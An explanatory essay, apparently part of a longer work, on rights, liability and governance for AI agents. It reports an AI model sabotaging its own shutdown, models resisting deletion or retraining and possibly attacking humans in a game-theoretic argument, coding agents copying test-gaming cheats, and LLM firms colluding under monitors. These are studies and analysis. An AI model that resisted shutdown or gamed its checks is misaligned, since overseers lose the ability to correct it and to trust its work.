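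Someone would also have to decide how long to keep an agent's record. Records of cheating might keep agents honest, as in the law merchant model, but a permanent blacklist would exclude an agent that once broke a contract by accident. Hadfield and Koh cite models in which deleting old records makes cooperation more robust. Agents might also falsify their records. In a model by the economist Harry Pei, cooperation always breaks down among long-lived players who can manipulate their records, though it sometimes survives among players with medium-length lives. If agents could sell their identities, a cheat could buy one with a clean record.

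### Humans and AIs as enemies

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that giving AI a form of personhood would protect humans. They focus on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work and can carry out long plans by itself. They assume that developers cannot reliably give such systems the goals they intend.

Under present law, an AI system is its developer's property. If it shares 40 per cent of the developer's goals and a replacement would share 80 per cent, the developer gains by replacing it. But the system cannot achieve its goals once the developer has deleted or retrained it, so it has a reason to resist. If it does, the police and perhaps the army will take the developer's side. The table gives Salib and Goldstein's payoffs, with the AIs' first. For humans, attacking includes shutting the AIs down or retraining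 them. For AIs, it means anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their own goals.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one facing the two neighbours who could trade or raid. But a fine would not help here, because the AIs already expect the worst that humans can do to them.

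A right not to be deleted would help only under certain payoffs. Suppose humans stop deleting AIs and merely make them work, which leaves the AIs with 1,500 and humans with 3,500. The AIs would then obey, since fighting brings them only 1,000. But such a bargain has to give the AIs more than 1,000 and humans more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone, so it is possible only if an unopposed attack brings more than 4,000. Salib and Goldstein show that it fails at 3,999. The AIs would also have reason to doubt the promise, because everything they gained from it would come at humans' expense.

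"AI Rights for Human Safety" proposes giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs such as deliberate destruction. A treaty in which humans and AIs agreed not to attack each other would be worthless, since a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small trades, such as computing time in exchange for the design of a vaccine. In the paper's model, each trade gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than the 5,000 it would get from a surprise attack, and an attack would end the trading.

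### Would trade keep the peace?

That calculation counts a gain in the distant future the same as a gain today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but that is true only if the players are extremely patient. If each side values the next trade at δ times the present one, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds the 5,000 from a surprise attack only when δ is above 0.9994. The deciding factor is how much the two sides gain from trade in a year. If they value next year's gains at 0.9 of this year's, trade has to bring each of them more than 500 a year, a tenth of the gain from attacking.

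Salib and Goldstein admit that mutual attack remains an equilibrium even when trade is worth more. An AI that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by waiting. Suppose lasting trade is worth *T* to each side, and the AIs believe that humans will keep the peace with probability *q*. Trading then brings the AIs *qT* on average, while attacking brings 5,000*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*). They do better to trade only if

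*q* > 1,000/(*T* − 4,000).

If *T* is 5,001, the AIs would have to be 99.9 per cent sure that humans would trade. They would have to be more than 50 per cent sure if *T* is 6,000, and a little more than 10 per cent sure if it is 14,000. Salib and Goldstein think that granting rights would itself help, because it would show the AIs that humans intended to trade.

The model also makes the two sides equally strong. In another of their examples, a war destroys 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. War is then worth 40 per cent to each, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than 40 per cent. But if the AIs had a nine in ten chance of winning, war would be worth 72 per cent to them and 8 per cent to humans. Both sides would still prefer peace, but humans could not get more than 28 per cent and might have to settle for little more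 than 8. Buchanan's disarmament contract had the same weakness.

A foreseeable shift in power is also dangerous. In this example, humans could fight now for 40 per cent or wait and get at most 28 per cent. Salib and Goldstein call this a Thucydides trap, after the Greek historian who blamed Sparta's war with Athens on its fear of Athens's growing power. They argue that trade avoids the trap by making everyone richer. Here, leaving aside what humans earned in the meantime, trade would have to increase total resources by more than 43 per cent to make waiting better for humans than fighting. To slow the shift, Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs to improve their own abilities without human oversight or to invest in weapons or political influence. They would base penalties on how much a breach helped an AI to escape control, because the breach might not yet have hurt anyone.

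An AI's rights would last only as long as humans enforced them. Salib and Goldstein reply that foreigners cannot vote, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their property becomes worthless, because that would end a profitable trade. But this incentive protects only partners who are hard to replace. Edward I could replace his Jewish lenders, and a developer with a newer model would likewise lose little by cheating the old one. Humans also do not act as a single group. Salib and Goldstein observe that a developer gets the whole benefit of shutting down a troublesome AI, while most of the risk of retaliation falls on everyone else. A developer might therefore break the peace even if humanity as a whole gained from keeping it.

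Finally, AIs must continue to need something from humans. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, which they illustrate with a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. Doing her own taxes would take half an hour and cost her $500 in lost fees, so she pays a slower accountant $300 instead. An AI that was better than humans at everything might likewise hire people to maintain its computers, if it was short of chips and could put every chip to better use. But this works only if people do not consume whatever the AI is short of. If it is short of energy, which people need to live, Salib and Goldstein accept that it would do better to seize the power supply and let people "starve in the dark".

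Peace also depends on nobody knowing when the trade will end. If both sides knew when human work would become worthless to AIs, each would expect the other to attack shortly before then, and would want to attack first.

The evidence that trade promotes peace comes from human groups. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious violence, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Neither case involved a trading partner whose abilities were rapidly overtaking the other's.

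Trade could therefore give humans and AIs a reason for peace, but Salib and Goldstein say that rights make no difference to AIs that humans can easily control, or to AIs so strong that they need nothing from humans. Legislators would have to recognise when AIs were between these two extremes, while that was still true.

### Rights and the off switch

If an AI could sue for deliberate destruction, a developer who deleted it might owe damages, and an operator might hesitate to shut it down in an emergency. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) cites several opponents of AI rights, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who said that people demanding such rights are making a huge mistake, and the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which calls for a ban on legal personhood for AI. The paper proposes to reconcile AI rights with safety by balancing rights against each other and requiring due process.

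One such arrangement would let an operator pause an agent at once and require a hearing only before deleting it permanently. Police may similarly arrest a suspect before a court has heard the case. A pause harms an agent much less than prison harms a person, because the operator can store the agent and restart it later. The arrangement answers the objection about emergencies, but not the worry that AIs that own property could pay lawyers and lobbyists to weaken the rule, as industries have done with rules that constrain them.

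### An assistant with seventeen copies

Legal personhood also requires knowing who the person is. Arbel and colleagues imagine a user who asks an AI assistant to speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in AIs from other companies. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because some of them have been using a defence contractor's network. Several of the AIs no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one named in the logs.

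Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. Thin identity links each action to a human, much as banks must know who their customers are. Thick identity groups AIs by the goals they share, so that a penalty falls on the agent it is meant to deter. They illustrate thick identity with a pair of twins, and a court has to know what each twin cares about to deter them. If one twin always takes the blame for the other, and the other does not care, punishment never deters the guilty one. If the twins care only that one of them succeeds, punishing just one is no use.

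Deleting one copy of an AI may be a weak penalty while other copies are still running. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial trials. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when the researchers told them that no other copy existed.

Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. It combines Hadfield and Koh's two approaches, since the company has its own assets and its human owners must register publicly. An AI manager holds a digital key that serves as an unforgeable signature. The manager can issue limited permissions, so that one copy of the AI may inspect the network but not change it, while another may spend up to $100. A bank only needs to check that the permission is valid. Whatever an AI does with a valid permission counts as the company's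 act, and the company cannot argue in its defense that a copy disobeyed.

A manager that gives broad powers to an AI with different goals may lose everything the company owns, so it has a reason to share control only with AIs whose goals match its own. Companies whose managers choose badly will run out of money and computing time. Arbel and colleagues expect each surviving company to behave like a single agent, without anyone having to decide which copies are the same AI.

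This is an ingenious way around a question philosophers have not settled, but it has gaps. Competition would select companies whose AIs work well together, and such a company may be very good at fraud. Only the threat of losing its assets deters it from fraud, and that threat is weak if the human owner can empty the account at any time. An AI that can steal computing time does not need a company.

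Delaware law requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons, so an AI could not sit on the board. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that existing law already lets software run other kinds of business. The entity for AI agents proposed in Delaware in 2026 would give such businesses their own legal form.

### What a copy owns and owes

*Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney and Morstatter, 2026) shows how much the law would have to specify about copies. In its simulation, sixteen AI providers plan routes for eight clients, and each provider's planning skill is copied once. The clients post 64 tasks and set aside payment in advance, and the tasks compete for four computing slots. The simulation runs under three rules about what a copy is.

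| What a copy is | Who owns the copied skill | Who owes the work | Who receives the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new supplier | The copy | The copy | The copy |
| Licensed capacity | The original provider | A temporary worker with no account | The original provider |
| A successor | The copy | The original and its copy jointly | Whichever of them does the work |

All 64 tasks succeed under every rule, with the same routes and completion times, so the technical record does not show which rule was in force. But the first rule leaves 40 economic participants, including the clients. The second leaves 24, plus 64 temporary workers that each existed for a single task. The third also leaves 40, but 16 of them are successors that inherit their originals' commitments and none of their money.

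The differences would matter when something went wrong. Suppose a client has lost 100 because of a bad route, and the original provider has 100 in its account. If the copy is a new supplier with an empty account, the client recovers nothing. Under the licence, her claim is against a worker that owns nothing and is about to disappear, unless the law also makes the original provider liable. If the copy is a successor, she can claim against the original provider, because the two owe the work jointly. Gurney and Morstatter did not test such cases, since every task succeeded and every provider started with nothing. They draw no conclusions about which rule is more efficient.

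### Thin companies and shared defects

Owners have a reason to prefer whichever rule leaves victims with the least to claim. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank studies this problem in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). Under limited liability, a company's owners can lose only what they have put into it. Zucca points out that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can split a business among many of them and put very little money in each.

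Suppose a business runs ten agents, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of doing 1,000 of damage. A yearly inspection costs 5 per agent and cuts that chance to 0.2 per cent, which prevents 8 of damage on average. If a single company owns all ten agents and has 1,000 in the bank, each inspection saves it almost 8, so it inspects them. If the owner instead divides the same 1,000 among ten companies with one agent each, no company can lose more than 100, so an inspection saves the owner only 0.8 and is no longer worth the 5 it costs.

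Many entities may also run on the same model and share its defects, but insurance works best when only a few customers have accidents at a time. Suppose a thousand companies use one model, and each year there is a 1-in-250 chance that a hidden defect causes all of them to do 1,000 of damage each, or a million in total. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive 99.5 per cent of years. This defect causes no harm in 99.6 per cent of years, so an insurer that covered nothing else could meet that standard without holding any capital against it.

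The developer is in the best position to find such a defect. Suppose a yearly test costs 1,000 and, by halving the chance of failure, prevents an average of 2,000 of damage a year. A developer that had to pay for all the damage would run the test, but one that had to pay for only 5 per cent would not, because the test would save it just 100. Zucca chose 5 per cent for comparison because lenders that bundle loans and sell them to investors must keep at least that share of the risk. By his reckoning, a developer should bear nearly all of the loss that the companies using its model cannot pay, and the full harm if nobody can observe its safety work.

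Zucca would therefore add up liability across all entities under common control and make developers hold capital against defects in their models. Arbel and colleagues prefer ordinary limited liability, partly because it would encourage people to use A-corps. They expect the cost of registering and funding each company to discourage owners from creating too many, and would let courts pursue owners who leave a company without enough money. Zucca's remedy is more reliable because a victim would not have to prove that each small company was underfunded. Arbel and colleagues' public register of owners would show which companies are under common control.

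Developers are harder to hold liable when they publish a model for anyone to download and modify. Hadfield and Koh note that courts have tended to excuse manufacturers when harm results from a user's action that the manufacturer could not foresee. A developer sued over a modified model would probably argue that the user's changes caused the harm, and the victim might be unable to show otherwise.

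## Do rules change how AI agents behave?

Liability can deter an AI agent only if the agent, or someone behind it, acts differently when the consequences change. Evidence of how people respond comes from centuries of merchants, landlords and cartels, while the evidence on AI agents comes mostly from simulations from 2025 and 2026. In these, researchers had large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play firms, fishers, workers and programmers under different rules.

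### A cartel without a meeting

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) put language models in charge of two firms that could each make two products. In each round the models chose how much to produce, and the price of a product fell as total output rose. The models could not talk to each other, but they saw past prices, quantities and profits, and they kept notes. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit.

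Such firms gain by dividing the market. Suppose two firms can each make two products. One firm makes the first for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and its rival's costs are the reverse. Each product's price is 100 minus half of its total output. If each firm does the best it can given the other's output, both sell both products at about 63, and each earns about 1,444 a round. If each sells only the product it makes more cheaply, the price rises to 70 and each earns 1,800. Either firm could then earn 2,000 by also selling some of its rival's product, but the rival would see this and could retaliate in the next round.

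The experiment paired GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash with themselves and each other, with 90 runs under each of three sets of rules. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues rated collusion from 0 to 4 by how far the firms specialised and how completely one firm dominated each product, compared with independent play.

| | No rules | Written prohibition | Monitored sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
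| Severe collusion (level 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average level | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

The written prohibition was a notice in each model's instructions that banned collusion, market division and holding back output, and warned that someone might be monitoring. It did not reliably improve behavior. When both firms ran on Grok-4 Fast, the average level fell from 3.20 to 2.40, but with GPT-5 Mini it rose from 2.93 to 3.60.

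Under the third set of rules, a simple program with fixed thresholds checked the public figures every round. It looked for firms that changed output in step, output that stopped varying between firms, products that one firm dominated, and firms that concentrated on one product. A second program then applied a published scale of penalties to offenders, starting with a warning, then a fine of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of the round's profit, and finally a suspension from all sales. Two clean rounds earned a firm a credit that reduced its fine.

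In the example above, dividing the market brings each firm an extra 356 a round. A fine of 35 per cent takes 630 of a firm's 1,800, so collusion is unprofitable if the firm expects a fine in more than 56 per cent of rounds. At the 75 per cent rate, that threshold falls to 26 per cent. Unlike Ann and Ben, who never had to pay their fine for raiding, these firms often paid theirs. Over the 90 runs, the programs issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

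Collusion fell in all six pairings of models, as Eucken, who wanted an office to police cartels, would have expected. But the programs penalised specialisation and dominance, which were also used to measure the programs' success. A pair of firms could satisfy them by each making some of both products while still keeping total output low. The firms' profits fell by about a sixth, but part of that was fines, so it is unclear how much customers gained. The notice to a sanctioned firm also included advice to diversify.

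### Laws that the fishers write

The experimenters wrote the rules for these firms, but in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), the agents write their own. Five agents share a lake for twelve rounds. Each needs 7 units of fish a round, and one that can't cover a shortfall from its savings is permanently eliminated. The fish left in the lake double every round, up to the lake's capacity. With a capacity of 100, the group can catch 50 a round indefinitely and needs only 35.

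After fishing, the agents talk, and any of them can propose a law, written as a short computer program. A law can cap catches, fine members, move fish through a common treasury or expel someone. Software tests each proposed law on a copy of the lake and shows the voters its effects. If a majority approves, the law runs automatically in every later round, so these agents have the honest enforcer that Ann and Ben could only assume. In the comparison groups, agents can talk but can't pass laws.

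Rehm ran eight models five times each in every condition. When fish were plentiful, groups that could make laws got through all twelve rounds without starvation in 75.0 per cent of runs, compared with 52.5 per cent for groups that could not. The p-value was 0.035, but it rose to 0.21 after correction for six comparisons, so the gain is suggestive at best. When the lake's capacity shrank to 65, both kinds of group succeeded in 5 per cent of runs. When it shrank to 56, lawmaking groups succeeded in 2.5 per cent and the others never did.

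A lake with a capacity of 56 yields 28 units a round, enough for four agents but not five. The group can survive by expelling one member early, and the agents recognised this. Laws that would immediately expel someone named in the preview made up 16.9 per cent of all proposals, the third most common kind after catch limits and welfare laws. But voters passed only 1.6 per cent of them, compared with 35.4 per cent of catch limits. Letting one agent enact laws alone raised survival in the shrinking lake to 15 per cent, which was not a significant improvement. Starting with a treasury of 100 units raised it to 27.5 per cent, and ten of the eleven surviving groups kept all five members.

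Rehm then put a single expulsion law to the vote repeatedly, changing only a few details. The law won 8 per cent of votes when it would expel a named agent at once, and 55 per cent when it would expel an unnamed agent in a later round. The voters understood what they were approving. Two thirds mentioned the expulsion when they explained their votes, and showing them the full program did not close the gap. The delay mattered more than leaving the agent unnamed, since a law that would expel an unnamed agent at once still won only 15 per cent.

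Buchanan's veil of uncertainty would predict much of this. Agents that could not tell whom the delayed law would expel supported it equally often whether it would expel them or someone else. When the ballot named the agent to be expelled, support fell by 39 percentage points among agents voting on their own expulsion and by about 5 among those voting on another's. The agents also considered whether expulsion was useful. When fish were plentiful, they backed a delayed expulsion much less than an otherwise identical law that raised the selected agent's catch limit, but they backed both about equally when the lake could not feed everyone.

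But their consent was easy to manipulate. In the worst lake, agents voted for their own immediate expulsion 34 per cent of the time. Adding one sentence about duty to the community raised this to 91 per cent, and adding one about acting in their own interest cut it to 2.5 per cent, although the lake and the law stayed the same. Buchanan treated unanimous agreement as evidence that a rule benefits everyone. Agreement among agents like these would be poor evidence of that, because whoever writes their instructions can largely decide how they vote.

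### Rewards instead of punishments

In Gürerk and colleagues' experiment, most students ended up in the group whose members could punish each other. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran a version of that game with seven copies of a model over 15 rounds. As in the student experiment, each player could contribute up to 20 tokens, contributions were multiplied by 1.6, and a player could use one token to punish another by three tokens or reward them by one.

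| | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini (medium) | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

Llama matched the students' contributions but almost never punished anyone. Rewards waste nothing, because the token only changes hands, but they are a weaker incentive than punishment. In a group of seven, a contributed token returns 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to the contributor, so keeping it gains her 0.77. One token of punishment cancels the gain from withholding almost four tokens, while one token of reward offsets the loss from contributing only 1.3. Llama's groups contained no free riders, so their results don't show whether rewards could control one.

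The last two models in the table are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. As a class they cooperated less, and o1-mini often gave maximising its own payoff as the reason for contributing nothing. This does not show that reasoning generally undermines cooperation, because all these models date from early 2025 or before and Rehm found the opposite in the worst lake. There, letting models reason at length raised survival from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent, because they proposed more expulsions and passed more of them.

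### Exchange rules and weak courts

Rules can also change results without changing how anyone behaves. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) gave four buyers values of 100, 90, 70 and 50 for a good, and four sellers costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The largest possible total gain was 120, from three trades. Four models traded under five sets of rules. In a call market, where everyone submits a sealed price and a program matches the highest bids with the lowest asks, the models captured 88.6 per cent of the possible gain. When the program paired buyers and sellers at random and each side made one offer, the models captured 56.4 per cent.

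Random pairing causes part of that gap, because it sometimes matches the buyer who would pay 50 with the seller whose cost is 85. Even if every pair that could gain from trading did trade, the average total would be about 101, or 84 per cent of the maximum. The rest of the gap comes from the agents' bids and asks.

The effect of a rule also depended on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash captured the whole gain in the call market but only 35 per cent in a continuous auction, where traders arrive one at a time and may accept an offer already on the table. Claude Sonnet 4.5 captured 81 per cent in that auction and 33 per cent in random pairs. A regulator who tested a market's rules on one model could therefore badly misjudge how another would perform under them. Chupilkin used only one set of values and costs and five trading periods per market, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other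 markets.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Law in Silico*, simulated weak and corrupt law. A company tries to maximise its profit at the expense of three workers, who can negotiate, sue, strike or commit sabotage. The workers' welfare averaged 58.8 on the study's index with no law, and 67.5 where a legislature could respond to their complaints with new laws. Without law, the company broke up protests by offering bonuses to some of the workers, much as the rulers in Cason and Mui's game bribed one subject and robbed the other. It tried this eight times in six runs, and after seven of those attempts at most one worker went on protesting.

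In the corrupt version, any ruling or law that favoured the workers had a 70 per cent chance of being reversed. The workers then brought 3.7 lawsuits per run instead of 7, while the company brought 4.3 instead of 0.8. In a separate comparison, charging workers for lawsuits and docking their pay for the time these took lowered their average welfare from 74.7 to 69.6.

These results are weak evidence. There were only six runs of each version, and if the published spreads measure variation between runs, the benefit from law is only about one and a half times its standard error. More seriously, language models also played the legislature and the judge, and decided what followed from each action. If a model has read that corrupt courts favour employers, it can reproduce that outcome both in how it plays the characters and in the consequences it gives their actions.

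In another part of the study, Wang and colleagues gave 10,000 simulated people realistic backgrounds and the chance to commit a crime. When the instructions said that serious consequences were likely, none of the people that the model Qwen2.5-72B simulated for one developed country committed a crime. Real people commit crimes even where penalties are severe, so the model seems to have applied a simplified lesson about deterrence. When Llama-3.3-70B was given no information about punishment, 36 per cent of the people it simulated for one developing country committed an assault, compared with a recorded rate of 0.01 per cent.

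### Copying a cheat

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents did real programming work, so no model had to invent the consequences. Each agent had to solve a problem with automatic tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. Under the instructions, agents were not allowed to write code to fit particular tests, and had to stop and report if they could not finish the task. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

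Seven per cent of agents cheated when working alone, compared with 94 per cent of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" in a shared record. The label itself affected how many agents cheated. In one experiment, 96 per cent copied a cheat marked as accepted. When agents were also told in an added line that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheat's author, 68 per cent copied it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 per cent of the agents that later saw those cheats also cheated.

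Merely telling lone agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests led 30 of 68 to cheat. Drivers in Massachusetts go by the speed the police tolerate rather than the posted limit, and these agents likewise went by what the checker accepted. Vaid suggests the label acts as permission. But a teammate's cheat also shows an agent how to pass a test that honest code cannot, which would explain why so many copied cheats that had been rejected.

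Warnings from honest teammates worked best when the record did not yet mark the cheat as accepted. After one warning, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent copied one marked as accepted. Human subjects also resisted a ruler far better when they could tell each other what they would do. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. It is less clear how long the habit lasts. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. But in the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem.

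Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes, however, that another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a model that behaves well in one setting may not do so in another.

### Incentives, wording or remembered examples?

An agent may follow a rule because the penalty for breaking it is too high, because the instruction sounds binding, or because its training data includes many stories in which people in its position behave that way. The reason matters for enforcement, because a court can fine any agent that owns something, but only the agent's operator writes its instructions.

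*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) comes closest to separating the effect of money from the effect of wording. Twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant under a regulation about certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. The table shows how often four of the models chose a certified supplier.

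| | "Requires", no fine mentioned | "Requires", small fine | "Not mandatory", large fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | 79% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 18% |

The small fine was $2,400 with an "unlikely" audit, so breaking the rule was cheaper than obeying it. Even so, it is odd that mentioning a fine made some models comply less. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to an experiment at day-care centres, where parents came late more often once they were fined for it, apparently because they treated the fine as a price. A simpler explanation is that the models expected stricter enforcement until the prompt described audits as unlikely.

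The last column is harder to explain by cost alone. The large fine was $7,200, and an audit was "likely". If the chance of paying the fine was above one third, the expected fine exceeded the $2,400 saved by using an uncertified supplier, yet Gemini chose a certified supplier only 18 per cent of the time. The permissive wording seems to have outweighed the expected fine, although certified suppliers' five-day delay in delivery may also have mattered. GPT-OSS-120B complied in all three cases, so the answer may differ between models.

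To separate the explanations, researchers could rerun the duopoly and change one thing at a time.

| Change | If incentives matter | If wording matters | If remembered examples matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fine rises from 10 to 30 per cent of profit | Collusion falls | Little change | Little change |
| The notice says "discouraged" instead of "prohibited" | Little change | Collusion rises | Little change |
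| The market becomes an invented game with the same payoffs | Little change | Little change | Behaviour changes |

With the earlier figures, a firm that pays a fine in every round of collusion does better to compete once the fine exceeds about 20 per cent of its profit, so the rates of 10 and 30 per cent lie on either side of that threshold. Some runs should also deduct fines without notice, and others should send notices without deducting anything, because Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues always did both.

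Models were probably trained on descriptions of the contribution game, so changing its multiplier would be a sharper test of whether they rely on memory. If the program multiplied contributions by 0.8 instead of 1.6, every token contributed would reduce the group's total. If it multiplied them by 8 in a group of seven, each token would return about 1.14 to the member who gave it, and even a selfish player should contribute everything. A model that responds to incentives would give nothing in the first game and all 20 tokens in the second, while one that had merely learned that good players contribute would give about the same in both.

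## Who would write and enforce the rules for AI agents?

In those experiments, the researchers wrote the rules, ran the software that enforced them and could end the game at any time. Nobody holds all these powers over agents that belong to different owners and trade on the open internet. By default, such agents will join the existing economy under laws that legislators wrote for people and companies. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect this to happen by accident and would rather design a partly separate economy first.

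### Markets with a border

Tomašev and his co-authors, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, describe a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets where agents trade with one another. The main design choice is how permeable its border should be, meaning how easily trouble can spread across it. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, automated trading helped send American share prices plunging before people could react. More capable agents could do the same in other markets. But a completely sealed market would be useless, because its agents couldn't do real tasks such as booking a hotel room.

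A separate currency could form part of the border between the agents' economy and the ordinary one. Suppose two assistants are trying to book the same room for the same night. One gives way, and the other pays it in agent money, which the first can later spend on a request that matters more to its user. Agents could make thousands of such payments without using a bank, and regulators could focus on the points where people exchange agent money for ordinary money.

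*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) sets out detailed rules for a market of AI agents. Every agent has an unforgeable identity tied to a legal owner, and a reputation that determines which jobs it can take. Before risky work, it posts a bond, which it loses if an independent overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently. Trading slows or stops automatically when there are signs of danger, such as a sudden jump in transactions. Agents also pay for the harm they do to shared resources. For example, an agent that fills a common database with near-copies of existing entries pays a higher fee for each one.

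The best argument for this approach is that regulators can observe dealings between agents much more easily than they can inspect a model's reasoning. The plan also has four layers of defence: the market's design, safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside law and insurance. If each layer misses one dangerous act in ten and they fail independently, only one act in 10,000 gets past all four. But the rate rises to one in ten if all four layers miss the same acts.

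Supervision would be expensive. Suppose 10,000 agents each ask once a minute to act in the outside world. If one person can check 200 requests a day, checking all 14.4 million daily requests would take 72,000 people. If overseers check only one request in a hundred, an agent that could gain 50 by cheating must stand to lose more than 5,000 to be deterred. A bond that large would keep out small, honest traders, which conflicts with Eucken's principle of open markets. *Distributional AGI Safety* acknowledges that human checkers may not keep up and suggests that weaker AI systems could help supervise stronger ones, though it says this needs more research.

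The paper also proposes keeping the triggers for intervention secret, because agents would learn to stay just below a known threshold. This is hard to reconcile with the rule of law, which requires known rules. Tax authorities reconcile the two by publishing the tax code but not how they choose whom to audit. An agent market's regulator could do the same, provided it never punished anyone for conduct that the published rules allow.

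It is less clear who would build the border. A company that isolates its agents may lose business to one that does not, so no company can create a separate economy alone. The design also needs a central registry and central brakes. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could capture this machinery and disable it or use it as a weapon. They call for accountable governors but don't explain how to get them, and they admit that many of their measures are not yet fully developed.

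### House rules

Companies that run platforms could start sooner. They can see what the agents on their platforms do, suspend the ones that cheat and replace a bad rule overnight. They also have a reason to act, because cheating drives customers away. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents dealing with each other on the open internet, without shared rules or a way to settle disputes, do not yet form a society. A platform can supply both. For instance, if the agents of wealthy users kept taking all the appointments at a popular clinic, the platform could limit how many each agent may book.

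But platforms profit from the rules they write. Lee and colleagues suggest that if agents trust one another's reviews, a platform could increase sales by displaying more of them. Users can leave a platform that serves them badly, but only if they notice. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) describes a trial in which AI agents bought and sold belongings for 69 Anthropic employees. In two simulated runs, a stronger model sold a broken folding bike for $65 and a weaker one sold it for $38. Yet people with the weaker model rated their deals about as fair as people with the stronger model did.

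Baronchelli expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. Suppose Ann's agent orders a hundred chairs from Ben's agent, which uses a different platform. Her platform's rules say an order lapses unless the seller confirms it within an hour, while his make it binding on both sides immediately. Ben ships the chairs two hours later without having confirmed the order, and Ann refuses to pay. Each platform sides with its own customer, and neither can overrule the other. Ben could sue, but a lawsuit over a small sum costs more than it recovers.

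Agents can also cause harm together without any of them breaking a rule. Suppose one bookseller's program sets its price 27 per cent above a rival's, and the rival's program sets its price 0.2 per cent below the first seller's. Both prices rise by about 27 per cent a round, so a $30 book costs more than $1 million after 44 rounds. Baronchelli recalls that in 2011 two programs that tracked each other's prices pushed a biology text on Amazon to $23.7 million. Amazon hosted both sellers and could have stepped in. If the sellers had used different platforms, each platform would have seen only one seller following a rule that looked harmless.

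Baronchelli rejects Thomas Hobbes's single sovereign and prefers to divide powers among institutions. Payment cards are a partly encouraging precedent. Banks compete for customers, but they accept a card network's rules on who bears the loss when a customer disputes a charge. Platforms that want each other's business have a similar reason to accept a common judge. But card networks have faced repeated antitrust cases over their fees, so a private judge that everyone depends on may need oversight too.

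### Agents legislate and people judge

A platform writes its rules, enforces them and judges complaints about them. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes giving these powers to separate bodies. Agents from many owners vote on rules for their joint work. The rules are smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically on a blockchain (a shared public record that is very hard to alter). Software carries out the rules, and people decide disputes. Every agent has a human owner who loses money if the agent misbehaves.

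The agents can legislate only on how to divide a project into tasks, what each task should pay and when it is due. Human founders write the constitution and the rules on voting, reputation and penalties. A proposal needs at least five sponsors, and 60 per cent of the agents must take part in the vote. Software then checks that the winning proposal fits the budget and the constitution.

This design is appealing because an owner can read the contract that binds other people's agents, even though she cannot inspect their reasoning or give them orders. AgentCity also has one panel of judges for everyone, which could hear the dispute over the chairs.

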